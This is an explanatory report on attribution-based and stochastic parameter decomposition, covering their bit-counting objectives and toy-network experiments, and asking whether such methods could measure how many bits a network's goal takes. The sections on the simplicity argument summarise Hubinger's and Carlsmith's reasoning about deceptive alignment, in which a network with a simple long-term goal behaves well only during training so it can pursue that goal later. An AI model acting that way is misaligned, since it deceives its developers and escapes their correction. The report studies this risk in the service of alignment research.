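# Parameter decomposition and the description length of a network's goal

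## Why would anyone want the description length of a network's goal?

Parameter decomposition methods split a trained neural network's parameters, the numbers set by training, into parts, most of which the network can do without on any one input. The researchers who developed these methods justify the split by the minimum description length principle, which says to choose, among several accounts of the same thing, the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Separately, some writers on AI safety argue that training favours goals with short descriptions, and that this could determine whether an advanced AI system ends up with the goal its developers intended. Their argument depends on how many of a network's bits describe its goal rather than its abilities, a number nobody has supplied. Parameter decomposition looks at first like a way to get it.

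A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. The largest language models have something like a trillion weights. Each layer's weights are arranged in tables called weight matrices. The layer multiplies the incoming list by a table to get the outgoing one, usually with a simple extra operation between multiplications, such as setting negative numbers to zero. The lists that pass through the network are called its activations, and they change with every input.

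The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, takes the amount of its input along one direction and outputs a proportional amount along another. Writing down a general thousand-by-thousand matrix takes a million numbers, but a rank-one matrix of the same size takes only two thousand, a thousand for each direction. Rank therefore roughly measures how much there is to describe in a matrix.

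### Counting bits

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it under a stated code, so it depends on the code. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, recall the rule that links codes to probabilities. For any probability distribution over messages, there is a code in which a message of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, and every code in which no codeword begins another corresponds to a distribution in the same way. Likely messages therefore get short codewords, and one of four equally likely messages takes two bits.

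A two-part code first sends a model and then sends the data in a code fitted to that model:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the model} + \text{bits for the data given the model}.$$

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, gets 900 heads, and wants to send a friend the exact sequence. Sending one bit per toss takes 1,000 bits. She can instead send the coin's bias first, as a whole percentage, which takes 7 bits, and then send the sequence in a code fitted to that bias. At a bias of 90%, each head takes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32, so the sequence takes 469 bits and the whole message 476. With only ten tosses and nine heads, the same method takes about 12 bits, while listing the tosses takes 10. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data using it. A more detailed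 model takes more bits to describe but shortens the encoded data, so it is worth using only when there is enough data for the bits saved to exceed the bits added.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't require choosing a model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal computer. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a tiny complexity, because a one-line program prints them, while the results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two well-known defects of this measure in a discussion of AI goals, *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023). Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, because one cannot always tell whether a shorter program would eventually finish and print the string. It also depends on the computer. Any universal computer can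 imitate any other if given a suitable translating program, so changing computers shifts every length by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore. Carlsmith is unsure when that is safe. This matters for goals, because a translating program could easily be thousands of bits long, while one of his estimates of the difference in complexity between two goals is fifty bits.

### Five features in two dimensions

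Counting the bits of one part of a network would be easy if each part had its own neurons. Often it does not. Superposition is the storing or computing of more features than a layer has neurons or dimensions, by letting the features overlap (a feature, here, is some property of the input). Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use a toy network that Elhage and colleagues devised in 2022 to exhibit it. The network receives five numbers, most of which are zero on any one input, squeezes them into two, and has to rebuild the original five:

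$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Here $W$ has two rows and five columns, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the two-dimensional middle layer. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so training spreads the five columns out like the corners of a regular pentagon.

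Suppose that the columns have length one and only the first feature is on, at full strength. Multiplying by $W^\top$ then gives 1 for the first feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours on the pentagon and about −0.81 for each of the two opposite corners. The last four values are interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and slightly negative constants in $b$ can remove the positive ones too. If several features are on together, their interference adds up and may get past the ReLU, so the arrangement relies on sparse inputs. Each of the two middle-layer numbers carries information about all five features, so no feature has its own neuron. The matrix has rank two, so a standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition finds at most two pieces in it, but anyone describing what the network does would want five.

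### The simplicity argument

Many different networks would do equally well on the same training data, and training produces one of them. Researchers call whatever influences which one it produces the inductive bias of training, and a bias towards simple networks is plausibly part of it. Some of that bias comes from explicit penalties on large weights, and some seems to arise without them. Mingard and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith cites, report that randomly chosen weights are more likely to implement simple functions than complicated ones. They also report that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce error, finds roughly the same networks as choosing weights at random and keeping only those that perform well.

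Hubinger and colleagues (2019) applied this to goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They studied networks that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. A bias towards short descriptions is one reason to expect such networks, since a general method for solving mazes takes fewer bits to describe than a list of every turn through one long maze. But the network's objective may differ from the one its developers rewarded. In their example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so developers can't tell from the agent's score which objective it learned.

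Training that favors simplicity might select a network with the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues reason that more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so a particularly short one is more likely to be found among the wrong ones. They expect that in most cases several networks with a wrong objective will be simpler than any network with the right one. They illustrate this with evolution. For early humans to have wanted to spread their genes as such, their brains would have needed an innate model of DNA, because they could not have learned about it from their surroundings. A desire for food and an aversion to pain took far less to specify.

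The paper also gives a rough quantitative version of the argument. If an objective's length in bits determines how easily training reaches it, then ruling out shorter objectives by adding training situations in which they fail becomes exponentially harder as the intended objective gets longer. An objective twenty bits long can have about a million shorter alternatives, and one thirty bits long can have about a billion.

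Three years later Hubinger gave the argument its cleanest form, and the one in which the missing number is easiest to see. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, treats a network as a world model, plus an optimisation procedure that works out how to achieve things, plus an objective. Any network that performs well on a hard enough task must understand the world and must plan competently, so he takes the first two pieces to be essentially the same in every candidate. Only the objective differs in length. He then compares networks that all behave perfectly in training:

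- In one, the objective is the intended goal written out in full, so it costs as many bits as the intended goal is complicated.
- In another, the objective is a pointer to the intended goal as the world model already represents it. That is cheaper, but the pointer has to pick out the right thing. Hubinger compares a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother.
- In the third, the objective is any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. The network works out for itself that it should behave well during training, so as to be able to pursue the coins afterwards. This is deceptive alignment.

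The objective in the third kind of network stays the same length however complicated the intended goal becomes, so Hubinger expects simplicity alone to favour deception once the intended goal is complicated enough. He concedes that a deceptive network has to do extra reasoning each time it runs, so a bias towards fast computation would count against it. But he doubts that such a bias is strong enough to help, because networks chosen for using little computation tend to generalise badly.

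Hubinger says that he does not know how many bits "underwater" developers are, and that the number matters a great deal. Ten bits would be manageable, perhaps by something as simple as training several networks and combining them, whereas ten thousand would mean rebuilding the training process. If each extra bit of description halves a network's chance of emerging from training, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely to emerge, and ten thousand make it less likely by a factor with about three thousand digits. He presents the three-piece network as a convenient simplification and does not claim that real networks look like it.

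### How large could the advantage be?

Carlsmith accepts Hubinger's three pieces for the sake of argument and tries to set an upper limit on the difference. He prefers to count parameters (individual weights), because training has a limited number of them and counting them avoids the choice of a programming language. He supposes that a model like GPT-4 has around a trillion. If at most 1% of them store concepts as complicated as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, then honesty takes at most about a million parameters. A network whose goal took a single parameter would therefore save at most about a millionth of its capacity compared with one whose goal spelled out honesty in full.

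Carlsmith thinks even that is far too high, because both networks need the concept of honesty anyway. A deceptive network has to know what its developers want in order to fake it. He therefore counts only the extra bits needed to make a concept into a goal once the world model already contains it. This report calls these marginal bits, the bits a part adds when the rest of the network is given. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the harder concept to store, but it is not obvious that making it a goal takes more parameters.

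Carlsmith gives a rough calculation of how much longer a pointer to a non-deceptive goal might be. If the world model is a database of $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion, fifty bits are enough to give each one a distinct address. If the simplest goal that would not lead to deception has an address of average length, pointing at it takes at most fifty bits more than pointing at the simplest deceptive goal. Even at a generous one parameter per bit, the difference is fifty parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith calls this an intuition pump and says the details would be tricky to work out. He concludes that deceptive goals probably are simpler, other things equal, but that the margin may be very small.

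Fifty bits is a small fraction of the network, but whether it is small for the argument depends on how training favors simpler algorithms. Carlsmith and Hubinger disagree more about this than about the figures. The mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other work and so raises performance, but fifty spare parameters in a trillion will hardly raise it. Hubinger treats simplicity as a prior probability. If a network's chance of emerging halves with each bit, a fifty-bit gap means odds of about $10^{15}$ to one. Carlsmith doesn't take that rule for granted, which seems right, since nobody has shown that it holds for large networks at a resolution of single bits. But because the rule might still hold, his arithmetic alone doesn't refute the argument. Measuring the gap would be useful on either view.

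Carlsmith also questions Hubinger's assumption that networks with different goals have identical capabilities. A deceptive network must also reason about when to behave and when to stop behaving, which may take extra weights. In that case, a network with a shorter goal would need a longer description for everything else, and measuring only the goal's length would be misleading. He also finds one implication of a strong simplicity bias hard to believe. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, training would tend to produce hydrogen maximisers even where hydrogen never came up.

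### From a total to a share

So the argument needs the description length of a network's goal separately from that of its capabilities, but the standard measures give a single figure for the whole network. File size is one such measure, and compressed file size is a better one. Kolmogorov complexity is another, but it can't be computed.

Urdshals and colleagues develop one of the most careful measures. They find the fraction of the space of possible weights whose predictions come within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a given model's, and take the negative logarithm of that fraction as the model's code length. If a network still works when its weights are slightly wrong, the fraction is large and a rough description of the weights is enough, so the code is short. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the fraction shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. With $n$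 data points, the sensible tolerance is about $1/n$, because the data can't support much more precision, just as ten tosses can't determine a coin's bias to twenty decimal places. The model part of the code is then about $\lambda \log n$ long.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated a local version of this coefficient for the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared it with how far each model could be compressed before its error rose by a fixed amount. Models with larger estimates were harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. They add that nobody knows the true coefficient for a large language model, so the comparison with compressibility is an indirect check on the estimates.

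All this is good evidence that a trained network has a meaningful total description length, but it does not separate the goal's share from the rest. Even if someone could train two networks that differed only in their goals, subtracting one total from the other would not work in practice. A trillion weights at four bits each come to four trillion bits, so a fifty-bit difference would be one part in eighty billion, and no estimate of a learning coefficient is anywhere near that precise.

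In parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. They want the network to need as few components as possible on each input, and each component to be as simple as possible, which in practice means low rank. Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in parameter space implements it. Removing that vector should change the network's output on inputs where the fact matters and leave it the same elsewhere.

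Parameter decomposition is attractive for measuring the description length of a network's goal. Its components sum to the trained weights, so they account for the entire network. They can share neurons, so superposition does not rule the method out from the start. Braun and colleagues also derive their training objective from a count of bits. If one component, or one group of them, determined what the network pursues, its bits would be the goal's share of the total, given some rule for dividing the bits that several mechanisms share.

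Braun and colleagues do not propose this use. The safety applications they suggest are detecting when a network relies on an unusual mechanism, and editing or removing particular mechanisms. Their experiments don't show whether a goal can be a component, as a fact about the sky may be. They worked with toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and considered the method too computationally demanding and too sensitive to its settings for anything larger. They also aimed to minimise the bits needed to describe the components in use on each data point, averaged over the training data, whereas the simplicity argument concerns the bits needed to write a goal into the weights once.

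## How does attribution-based parameter decomposition split weights and count bits?

Braun and colleagues published attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. The method leaves a trained network unchanged and trains a separate set of randomly initialized parameter components. Training aims simultaneously to make the components sum to the network's weights (faithfulness), use few of them on any one input (minimality), and keep their rank low (simplicity).

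Attribution-based parameter decomposition requires components to be faithful, minimal and simple, because dropping any of these requirements allows useless answers. Without simplicity, a single component could hold the entire network. It would match the original weights exactly, and the network would use only one component on every input, but we would learn nothing from it. Without minimality, every weight could be its own component. Each component would be as simple as possible, but the network would need nearly all of them on every input. Without faithfulness, the components could describe a different network that happens to behave the same way.

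Components can also partly cancel one another. A network weight of 2 can be the sum of 5 in one component and −3 in another. Braun and colleagues allow this because a mechanism need not line up with individual weights, and standard methods such as singular value decomposition allow it too. This cancellation makes it harder to tell when the network isn't using a component.

### Why unused components must be removable in any combination

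Braun and colleagues show with a counterexample that it is not enough to run the network with only the chosen components and check that the output stays the same. An unchanged output makes the other components appear to be doing nothing, but the test is too weak.

Suppose a network can answer questions about French, chess and arithmetic. Someone trains three new networks of the same shape, one on each subject, and uses their weights as the first three components. For the last component she takes whatever is left over:

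$$P_4 = \theta^* - (P_1 + P_2 + P_3),$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original network's weights. The four components add up exactly. On any chess question, the chess component alone gives the right answer, so the network seems to need one component per input. But the three expert networks came from separate training runs and need not resemble anything inside the original.

The trick fails when only some of the supposedly unused components are removed. Take away just the French component on a chess question, and what runs is the original network minus a French network's weights, which will normally play bad chess. The French, arithmetic and leftover components were not idle. They were cancelling one another. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the output survive the removal of unused components in any combination and by any amount:

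$$f\Big(x \;\Big|\; \sum_{c\ \text{used}} P_c + \sum_{c\ \text{unused}} m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*) \quad \text{for every choice of } m_c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Here $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and $m_c$ is the fraction of component $c$ that remains. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) summarize the condition as requiring that every subset of components that includes the important ones be enough to compute the output.

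The condition assumes that mechanisms combine by adding their weights, which Braun and colleagues regard as an open empirical question for large networks. The condition is also impossible to check in full, because with a hundred unused components there are about $10^{30}$ ways to remove some and keep others, before counting partial removals. The method therefore has to estimate which components matter on each input.

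### Counting the bits for one input

The description-length formula comes from a communication problem. Suppose someone wants to tell a friend which components a network used on one input, and how strongly it used each one. The friend already has the list of all $C$ components, and writing down one strength to the necessary precision takes $\alpha$ bits. Braun and colleagues use a component's attribution as its strength, which is an estimate of how much the output depends on that component.

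She could send a strength for each of the $C$ components, which takes $C\alpha$ bits. Or she could send an index and a strength for only the components in use. An index that picks out one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, so each component in use takes $\log_2 C + \alpha$ bits. With 1,024 components and 10 bits per strength, the full list takes 10,240 bits. If the network uses only 20 components on this input, the short list takes 400 bits.

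This assumes that every component is a rank-one matrix in one layer. Some mechanisms don't fit that. Sharkey's standard example is the days of the week, which some language models represent as seven points in order around a circle. (Lee Sharkey is one of the method's developers.) An operation on the circle needs two dimensions at once, and it makes more sense to describe it as one mechanism of rank two than as several of rank one. Braun and colleagues treat such a mechanism as a group of rank-one parts that share a single index but each have their own strength. A component then costs

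$$\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c \ \text{bits},$$

where $r_c$ is its total rank, summed over all the network's weight matrices. The description length of what the network does on input $x$ is the total over the components in use:

$$L(x) = \log_2 C \times (\text{number of components in use}) \;+\; \alpha \times (\text{total rank of the components in use}).$$

Minimizing this count favors both minimality (fewer components in use) and simplicity (lower total rank of those components). The method tries to minimize the average of $L(x)$ over the training data while keeping the sum of the components equal to the network's weights.

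The total number of components, $C$, has little effect on the bit count. Doubling $C$ adds one bit for each component in use, and the formula includes nothing for storing the components. Faithfulness keeps the number of components down. Braun and colleagues contrast parameter components with a sparse dictionary, an older tool that describes a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. A larger dictionary can always describe a simple linear layer in finer pieces that are each used more rarely. They argue that parameter components can't multiply in this way because the extra pieces would no longer add up to the original weights.

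### When two parts become one

The same formula determines when two rank-one parts should count as one mechanism. Say that a part fires on an input if the network uses it there. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the fractions of inputs on which parts A and B fire, and $p_{\text{either}}$ the fraction on which at least one of them does. Kept apart, they cost on average

$$(p_A + p_B)(\alpha + \log_2 C)$$

bits per input. Merged, they form a rank-two component that counts as in use whenever either part fires, and it costs one index and two strengths each time:

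$$p_{\text{either}}\,(2\alpha + \log_2 C).$$

Merging is worthwhile when the second quantity is smaller. Merging saves an index whenever the two fire together, but wastes a strength whenever only one fires.

Take $\alpha = \log_2 C = 10$, and let each part fire on 10% of inputs. Apart, they cost 4 bits per input on average. If they fire together on 8% of inputs, at least one fires on 12%, and the merged component costs 3.6 bits, so they should merge. If they fire together on only 5%, the merged component costs 4.5 bits and they should stay apart. The break-even point is two thirds: each part must share more than two thirds of its firings with the other. For any two parts that fire equally often, the required share is

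$$\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 C}.$$

$\alpha$ sets how finely the method splits the weights. At $\alpha = 0$ a strength takes no bits, so any overlap makes merging worthwhile and everything ends up in one component, the original network. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the share of firings that parts must have in common to merge rises to 100%, and all the components stay rank one. With 1,024 components, parts must share a sixth of their firings to merge when $\alpha$ is 1, and 86% when $\alpha$ is 30.

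The same arithmetic gives a different threshold if one part fires only when a more common part does. With $\alpha = \log_2 C$, the two merge if the rarer part fires on more than half of the inputs where the more common part fires. A part that fires on every input would therefore merge with any part that fires on more than half of them.

The method can join things that people would call separate. Filan (2025) raised this problem with Sharkey in *41*, an episode of his interview podcast, using the example of a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving. Describing them together takes the same amount of machinery as describing them separately, but one fewer component, so it looks as if the method would treat them as one part. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed with Filan that the method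 needs inputs that use one without the other. For instance, a mechanic might run the wheels on a treadmill to check the speedometer while nobody steers.

Some networks may not have such inputs. Sharkey thinks that small networks trained only on modular addition might use all their mechanisms all the time. The method would then return the original network, a consequence he accepts. Similarly, if a network uses its goal on every input, the shortest description combines the goal with whatever else the network always uses.

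### One training step

Gradient descent can't minimise $L(x)$ directly, because the number of components in use and the rank of a matrix both change in jumps. Braun and colleagues replace each with a quantity that changes smoothly. Each training step processes a batch of inputs, typically about two thousand, as follows.

1. **Attributions.** The method runs the original network and computes the gradient of each output with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the output would change if the weight changed slightly. It multiplies each gradient by the component's own value for that weight and adds up the results. This estimates how much the output would change without the component. With $d$ outputs, the attribution is the root mean square of these estimates:

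$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x \mid \theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\, P_{c,i}\Big)^2 }.$$

2. **Batch top-k.** The method keeps the components with the largest attributions across the whole batch, at an average of $k$ per input. With 2,048 inputs and $k = 1.28$, it keeps the 2,621 largest. An input that needs three components can have three, and an input that needs none can have none.

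3. **Sparse forward pass.** For each input, the method adds up only the components it kept there and runs the network with those weights.

4. **Losses.** The method measures how far it is from each of the three requirements and adjusts the components to reduce the total.

The minimality loss is the difference between the sparse forward pass and the original output. Reducing it makes the kept components better at reproducing the output on that input, which tends to raise their attributions on similar inputs later. According to Sharkey, this separates two components that each partly handle the same feature. One usually has a slightly larger attribution, so the method keeps it and trains it on the feature, which increases the gap between their attributions.

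In some experiments Braun and colleagues also trained the sparse pass to match the activations inside the network, because different computations can give the same output. They say that how closely to match them is an open problem. Theories of computation in superposition predict that unused components add noise to these activations, which the network later filters out, so a perfect match would reproduce the noise.

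The simplicity loss is a proxy for rank. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. Braun and colleagues raise each singular value to a power $p$, which they set at 0.9 or 1, and add up the results, a measure based on the Schatten norm. At $p = 0.9$, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 has a penalty of 1. If the same total squared weight is spread evenly over two directions, with singular values of 0.71 each, the penalty is 1.46. Reducing the penalty therefore tends to push matrices towards low rank. But the penalty also falls when a component gets smaller, even if its rank stays the same.

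The full loss is

$$\sum_i \Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2 \;+\; \beta\, D\big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\, f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{c\ \text{kept}}\ \sum_{m} |\lambda_{c,m}|^p,$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the kept components, $D$ measures the distance between two outputs, and the $\lambda_{c,m}$ are all the singular values of component $c$. The network's constants, its biases, stay outside the split as one component that is always on.

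The sparse pass tests only one combination of components, with everything outside the top $k$ removed completely. The expert networks would pass that test if the method selected the right expert, so protection against them has to come from the attributions. The method computes attributions on the original network, where the leftover component is present and would normally have a large effect. That component should therefore often be among the top $k$ and make the output wrong.

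That protection depends on how accurate the gradients are. Filan pointed out that pressing a car's brake pedal slightly would slow the car even at moments when the driver isn't using the brakes, so a gradient might count the brakes as always in use. Sharkey answered that the gradient is meant to estimate the effect of removing the brakes, which changes nothing until someone needs them, but he agreed that the estimate is crude.

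His example of a failure comes from attention, the part of a language model that weighs earlier words against one another. When nearly all the weight is on one word, small changes to the parameters hardly change the output. The attribution is therefore close to zero, even though removing the component entirely might change the output a lot.

### Recovering five features from two dimensions

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, starting with the toy model of superposition, which represents five features in two dimensions. An input with one active feature needs only that feature's column of the weight matrix $W$, so the correct decomposition has five components, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. The components add up to $W$, and each has rank one.

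The method found five components close to these. Braun and colleagues measured how close by comparing each column of $W$ with the matching column of its best component. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, averaged 0.998, equivalent to an angle of under four degrees. In a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions, it averaged 0.996.

The components pointed in the right direction but were too short, averaging 0.893 of the true column's length in the small network and 0.935 in the large one. Since the components still added up to $W$, the missing part of each column had to be spread in small amounts across components for other features. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty, which rewards smaller weights, was competing with the need to reproduce a noisy output.

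A later result supports the view that the shrinkage came from the method. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) decomposed the same two kinds of network with a successor method that learns to predict which parts each input needs and uses neither gradient attributions nor the Schatten penalty. The cosine similarities rose to 1.000 and the length ratios to 0.993 and 1.010.

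The small network was also hard to decompose. Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Sharkey thinks the difficulty arises partly because two dimensions leave little room for directions to move past one another during training.

A slightly different network is more informative about always-on mechanisms. It has an extra matrix in the middle that copies or rotates the compressed numbers, and every input uses the whole matrix. The correct decomposition therefore has one component per feature plus one for the middle matrix. Sharkey told Filan that the attribution method should find this, and that he would like to see someone confirm it. Bushnaq and colleagues built the copying version in their 2025 paper and report that the attribution method failed on it, while its successor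 succeeded.

### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

The superposition model only stores features, whereas a network must also compute with them. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a network with 100 inputs, each one active 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$ it had to produce

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i).$$

A connection around the layer carries $x_i$ through unchanged. The layer must compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Assigning one neuron to each of the first 50 functions would compute those perfectly and get the rest wrong. The trained network did better on average by spreading each function over several neurons and letting the functions overlap. It still made errors. When one input was 1, it gave about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

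Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation rather than computation in superposition because they couldn't establish how much it depended on sparse inputs.

The experiment started with 130 components because some always die during training, meaning they never respond to any input. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used much the same neurons as the original network did for that function. To test whether unused components could be removed, the experiment took an input with one active feature and removed a random half of the components, always keeping the one for that feature. Over 10,000 repetitions, the output barely changed. When the removed half included the relevant component, the output was badly wrong.

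This is a direct but partial test of the condition that expert networks fail to meet, and it is stronger evidence than the match with the neurons. But over the whole set of inputs, the errors fell into two clusters, because some components also carried part of a second function. Removing one of those components increased the error whenever the second function was in use.

The value of $k$ accounts for much of this. A batch of 2,048 inputs has about 2,048 active features, but $k = 1.28$ makes the method keep 2,621 components. Components that play only a small part in a function fill the several hundred extra places, so some functions spread over more than one component. The error on those functions was large when only one component was allowed per input.

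At $k = 1$ there are no spare places on average, and fewer functions were spread across several components. But about half of the batches then have more active features than places, and the method learned more components that each computed two functions. Braun and colleagues found in a two-layer network that limiting components to rank one in each matrix nearly removed both faults, because a rank-one matrix has no room for two functions.

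Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded that part of the split was wrong. The layer has an input matrix, which feeds the neurons, and an output matrix, which passes on their results. The attribution method cut both into about 100 pieces, one per function. Their successor method cut the input matrix the same way but left the output matrix whole, as a single rank-50 component used on every input. They think their version is accurate and that the earlier one went wrong because of a poor choice of $k$.

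With 130 components, an index takes about 7 bits. If $\alpha$ is 10 and the input has one active feature, the earlier split has a description length of 27 bits, for one index and two strengths. The later split takes 17 bits for the piece of the input matrix and 507 for the output matrix, or 524 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues reject the earlier split, although its description is almost twenty times shorter.

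A short description supports a split only if the unused parts can be removed, and the earlier paper's random removals suggested that they nearly could be. But one badly chosen setting could change the bit count considerably, even in a network small enough that its designers thought they knew the answer. That is a reason for caution when using such a split to estimate how many bits a goal takes to describe.

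### Two layers, and a network built by hand

Mechanisms in real networks may span several layers. Braun and colleagues repeated the 100-function task with the 50 neurons split between two layers, starting with 200 components in case 100 became inactive. The method again found components for individual functions, and these had weights in both layers when the network used neurons in both. The decomposition was less clean than in one layer, and more components computed two functions.

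Filan worried that these tests all check whether the method can find a known input and output, which doesn't show that it can find the steps of a computation. Sharkey shared the worry. The paper's closest example of a network with known steps is one the researchers wrote by hand.

The network takes as input a number between 0 and 5 and four switches, each on 5% of the time. Each switch turns on one of four functions, each a sum of a sine and a cosine, and the network adds up the functions that are on. Each function has its own ten neurons, usually spread over two layers, so the correct split is clearly four components, each holding the weights for one function.

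The four components reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly, but some had weights where the network had none. In two cases, a function's output weights were in another component. This was the best of many runs, and minor changes to the settings made the results much worse. Braun and colleagues thought a hand-written network might be harder to split than a trained one. Sharkey blamed the gradient attributions and said the team had struggled a lot with the network.

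Another possible cause, according to Braun and colleagues, is that the formula adds up rank matrix by matrix, so a computation that runs through two layers can take more bits than essentially the same computation in one. A component's description length then depends partly on how the network is arranged. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores the layers, and speculatively suggest a version of the learning coefficient.

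### Settings chosen by looking at the answer

All these results depended on tuning. Braun and colleagues say that the experiments needed a lot of it, and that components still mixed mechanisms, which they put down to the top-k step. The settings they ended with were these:

| Network | Active features per input, on average | $k$ | Weight on minimality, $\beta$ | Weight on simplicity, $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
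| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
| Hand-written network, 4 functions | 0.2 | 0.222 | 5 | 5 |

Braun and colleagues caution that they didn't study these differences rigorously, and expect more uniform settings would give similar results. They also found the weights on the losses mattered a lot, and $k$ somewhat less. The natural choice for $k$ is the average number of active features, but in practice it ranged from half of that to 1.28 times it.

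Sharkey explained that they chose $k$ by searching for the value that produced the correct mechanisms, which they already knew. Nobody could do that with a language model, because its mechanisms are unknown.

Filan thought that description length should make the search unnecessary. The minimum description length principle can determine how many terms to use when fitting a curve to data, and he asked why it couldn't also determine the number of components. Sharkey answered that some of the quantities are continuous, so one has to decide how much error is acceptable and how simple the components must be before minimizing their number. He expected a range of best trade-offs, with no single optimum.

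Filan suggested handling precision by finding how coarsely the weights could be rounded before the network's performance dropped. Sharkey agreed that a better method than the current one should be possible.

The paper reports no description length in bits for any of its networks. In the derivation, $\alpha$ is the number of bits in a strength, but in training it is the weight on a Schatten penalty, which the researchers adjusted between 0.7 and 20 until the right components appeared. The paper argues that a good split should have a short description, and gives evidence that a careful search can find nearly the right split in networks with up to a hundred functions.

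The method also needs too much memory and computation to use on large networks. Every component is as large as the network, so 130 components take the memory of 130 networks. Each step needs a separate backward pass for every output, and a language model typically has tens of thousands of outputs. Braun and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, the resources needed grow roughly with the square of the number of weights. They expected to need far less by restricting components to low rank and to a few layers, since theories of computation in superposition predict that most mechanisms are small.

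## How does stochastic parameter decomposition decide which parts an input needs?

Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, has the same aim as the attribution-based method but replaces most of its procedure. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small predictor to estimate how much of each piece each input needs. It then checks the estimates by removing pieces at random.

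The faults of the older method made one another worse. A wrong attribution put the wrong components into the sparse pass, and training then adjusted those components to do what other components should have done. Components outside the top $k$ got no correction on that input, because only the selected ones took part in the sparse pass. The simplicity penalty also shrank components that already pointed the right way, so other components had to compensate.

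### Rank-one pieces and how far they can go

The new method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top.$$

Here $V_c$ is the subcomponent's input direction and $U_c$ its output direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so features in superposition can each have their own.

This saves a lot of memory. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the two decomposed matrices have 100,000 weights in total, so the older method's 130 full-size components take 13 million numbers. A subcomponent of either matrix takes 1,050 numbers, so 100 subcomponents for each matrix take 210,000, plus about 10,000 for the predictors.

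The causal importance of a subcomponent on an input $x$, written $g_c(x)$, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the fraction of the subcomponent the network must keep for its output to stay the same. An importance of 0.95 means that up to 5% of it can go. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ drawn at random between 0 and 1},$$

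so the mask always lies between the importance and 1. The importances are right if the output survives every possible draw of the $r_c$. This is the condition that Braun and colleagues imposed on unused components, extended to components that an input needs only in part.

Computing these importances directly is infeasible because it would mean trying every combination of removals, so the method learns to predict them. For each subcomponent, it feeds the inner activation $h_c = V_c^\top a$, where $a$ is the list of activations entering the layer, to a tiny network with 16 neurons in most of the experiments, then clips the result between 0 and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues think that in theory any way of predicting importances would do. With sparse dictionaries, by contrast, they think a very elaborate rule for reading a feature out of the activations would raise doubts about whether the network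 itself represents that feature.

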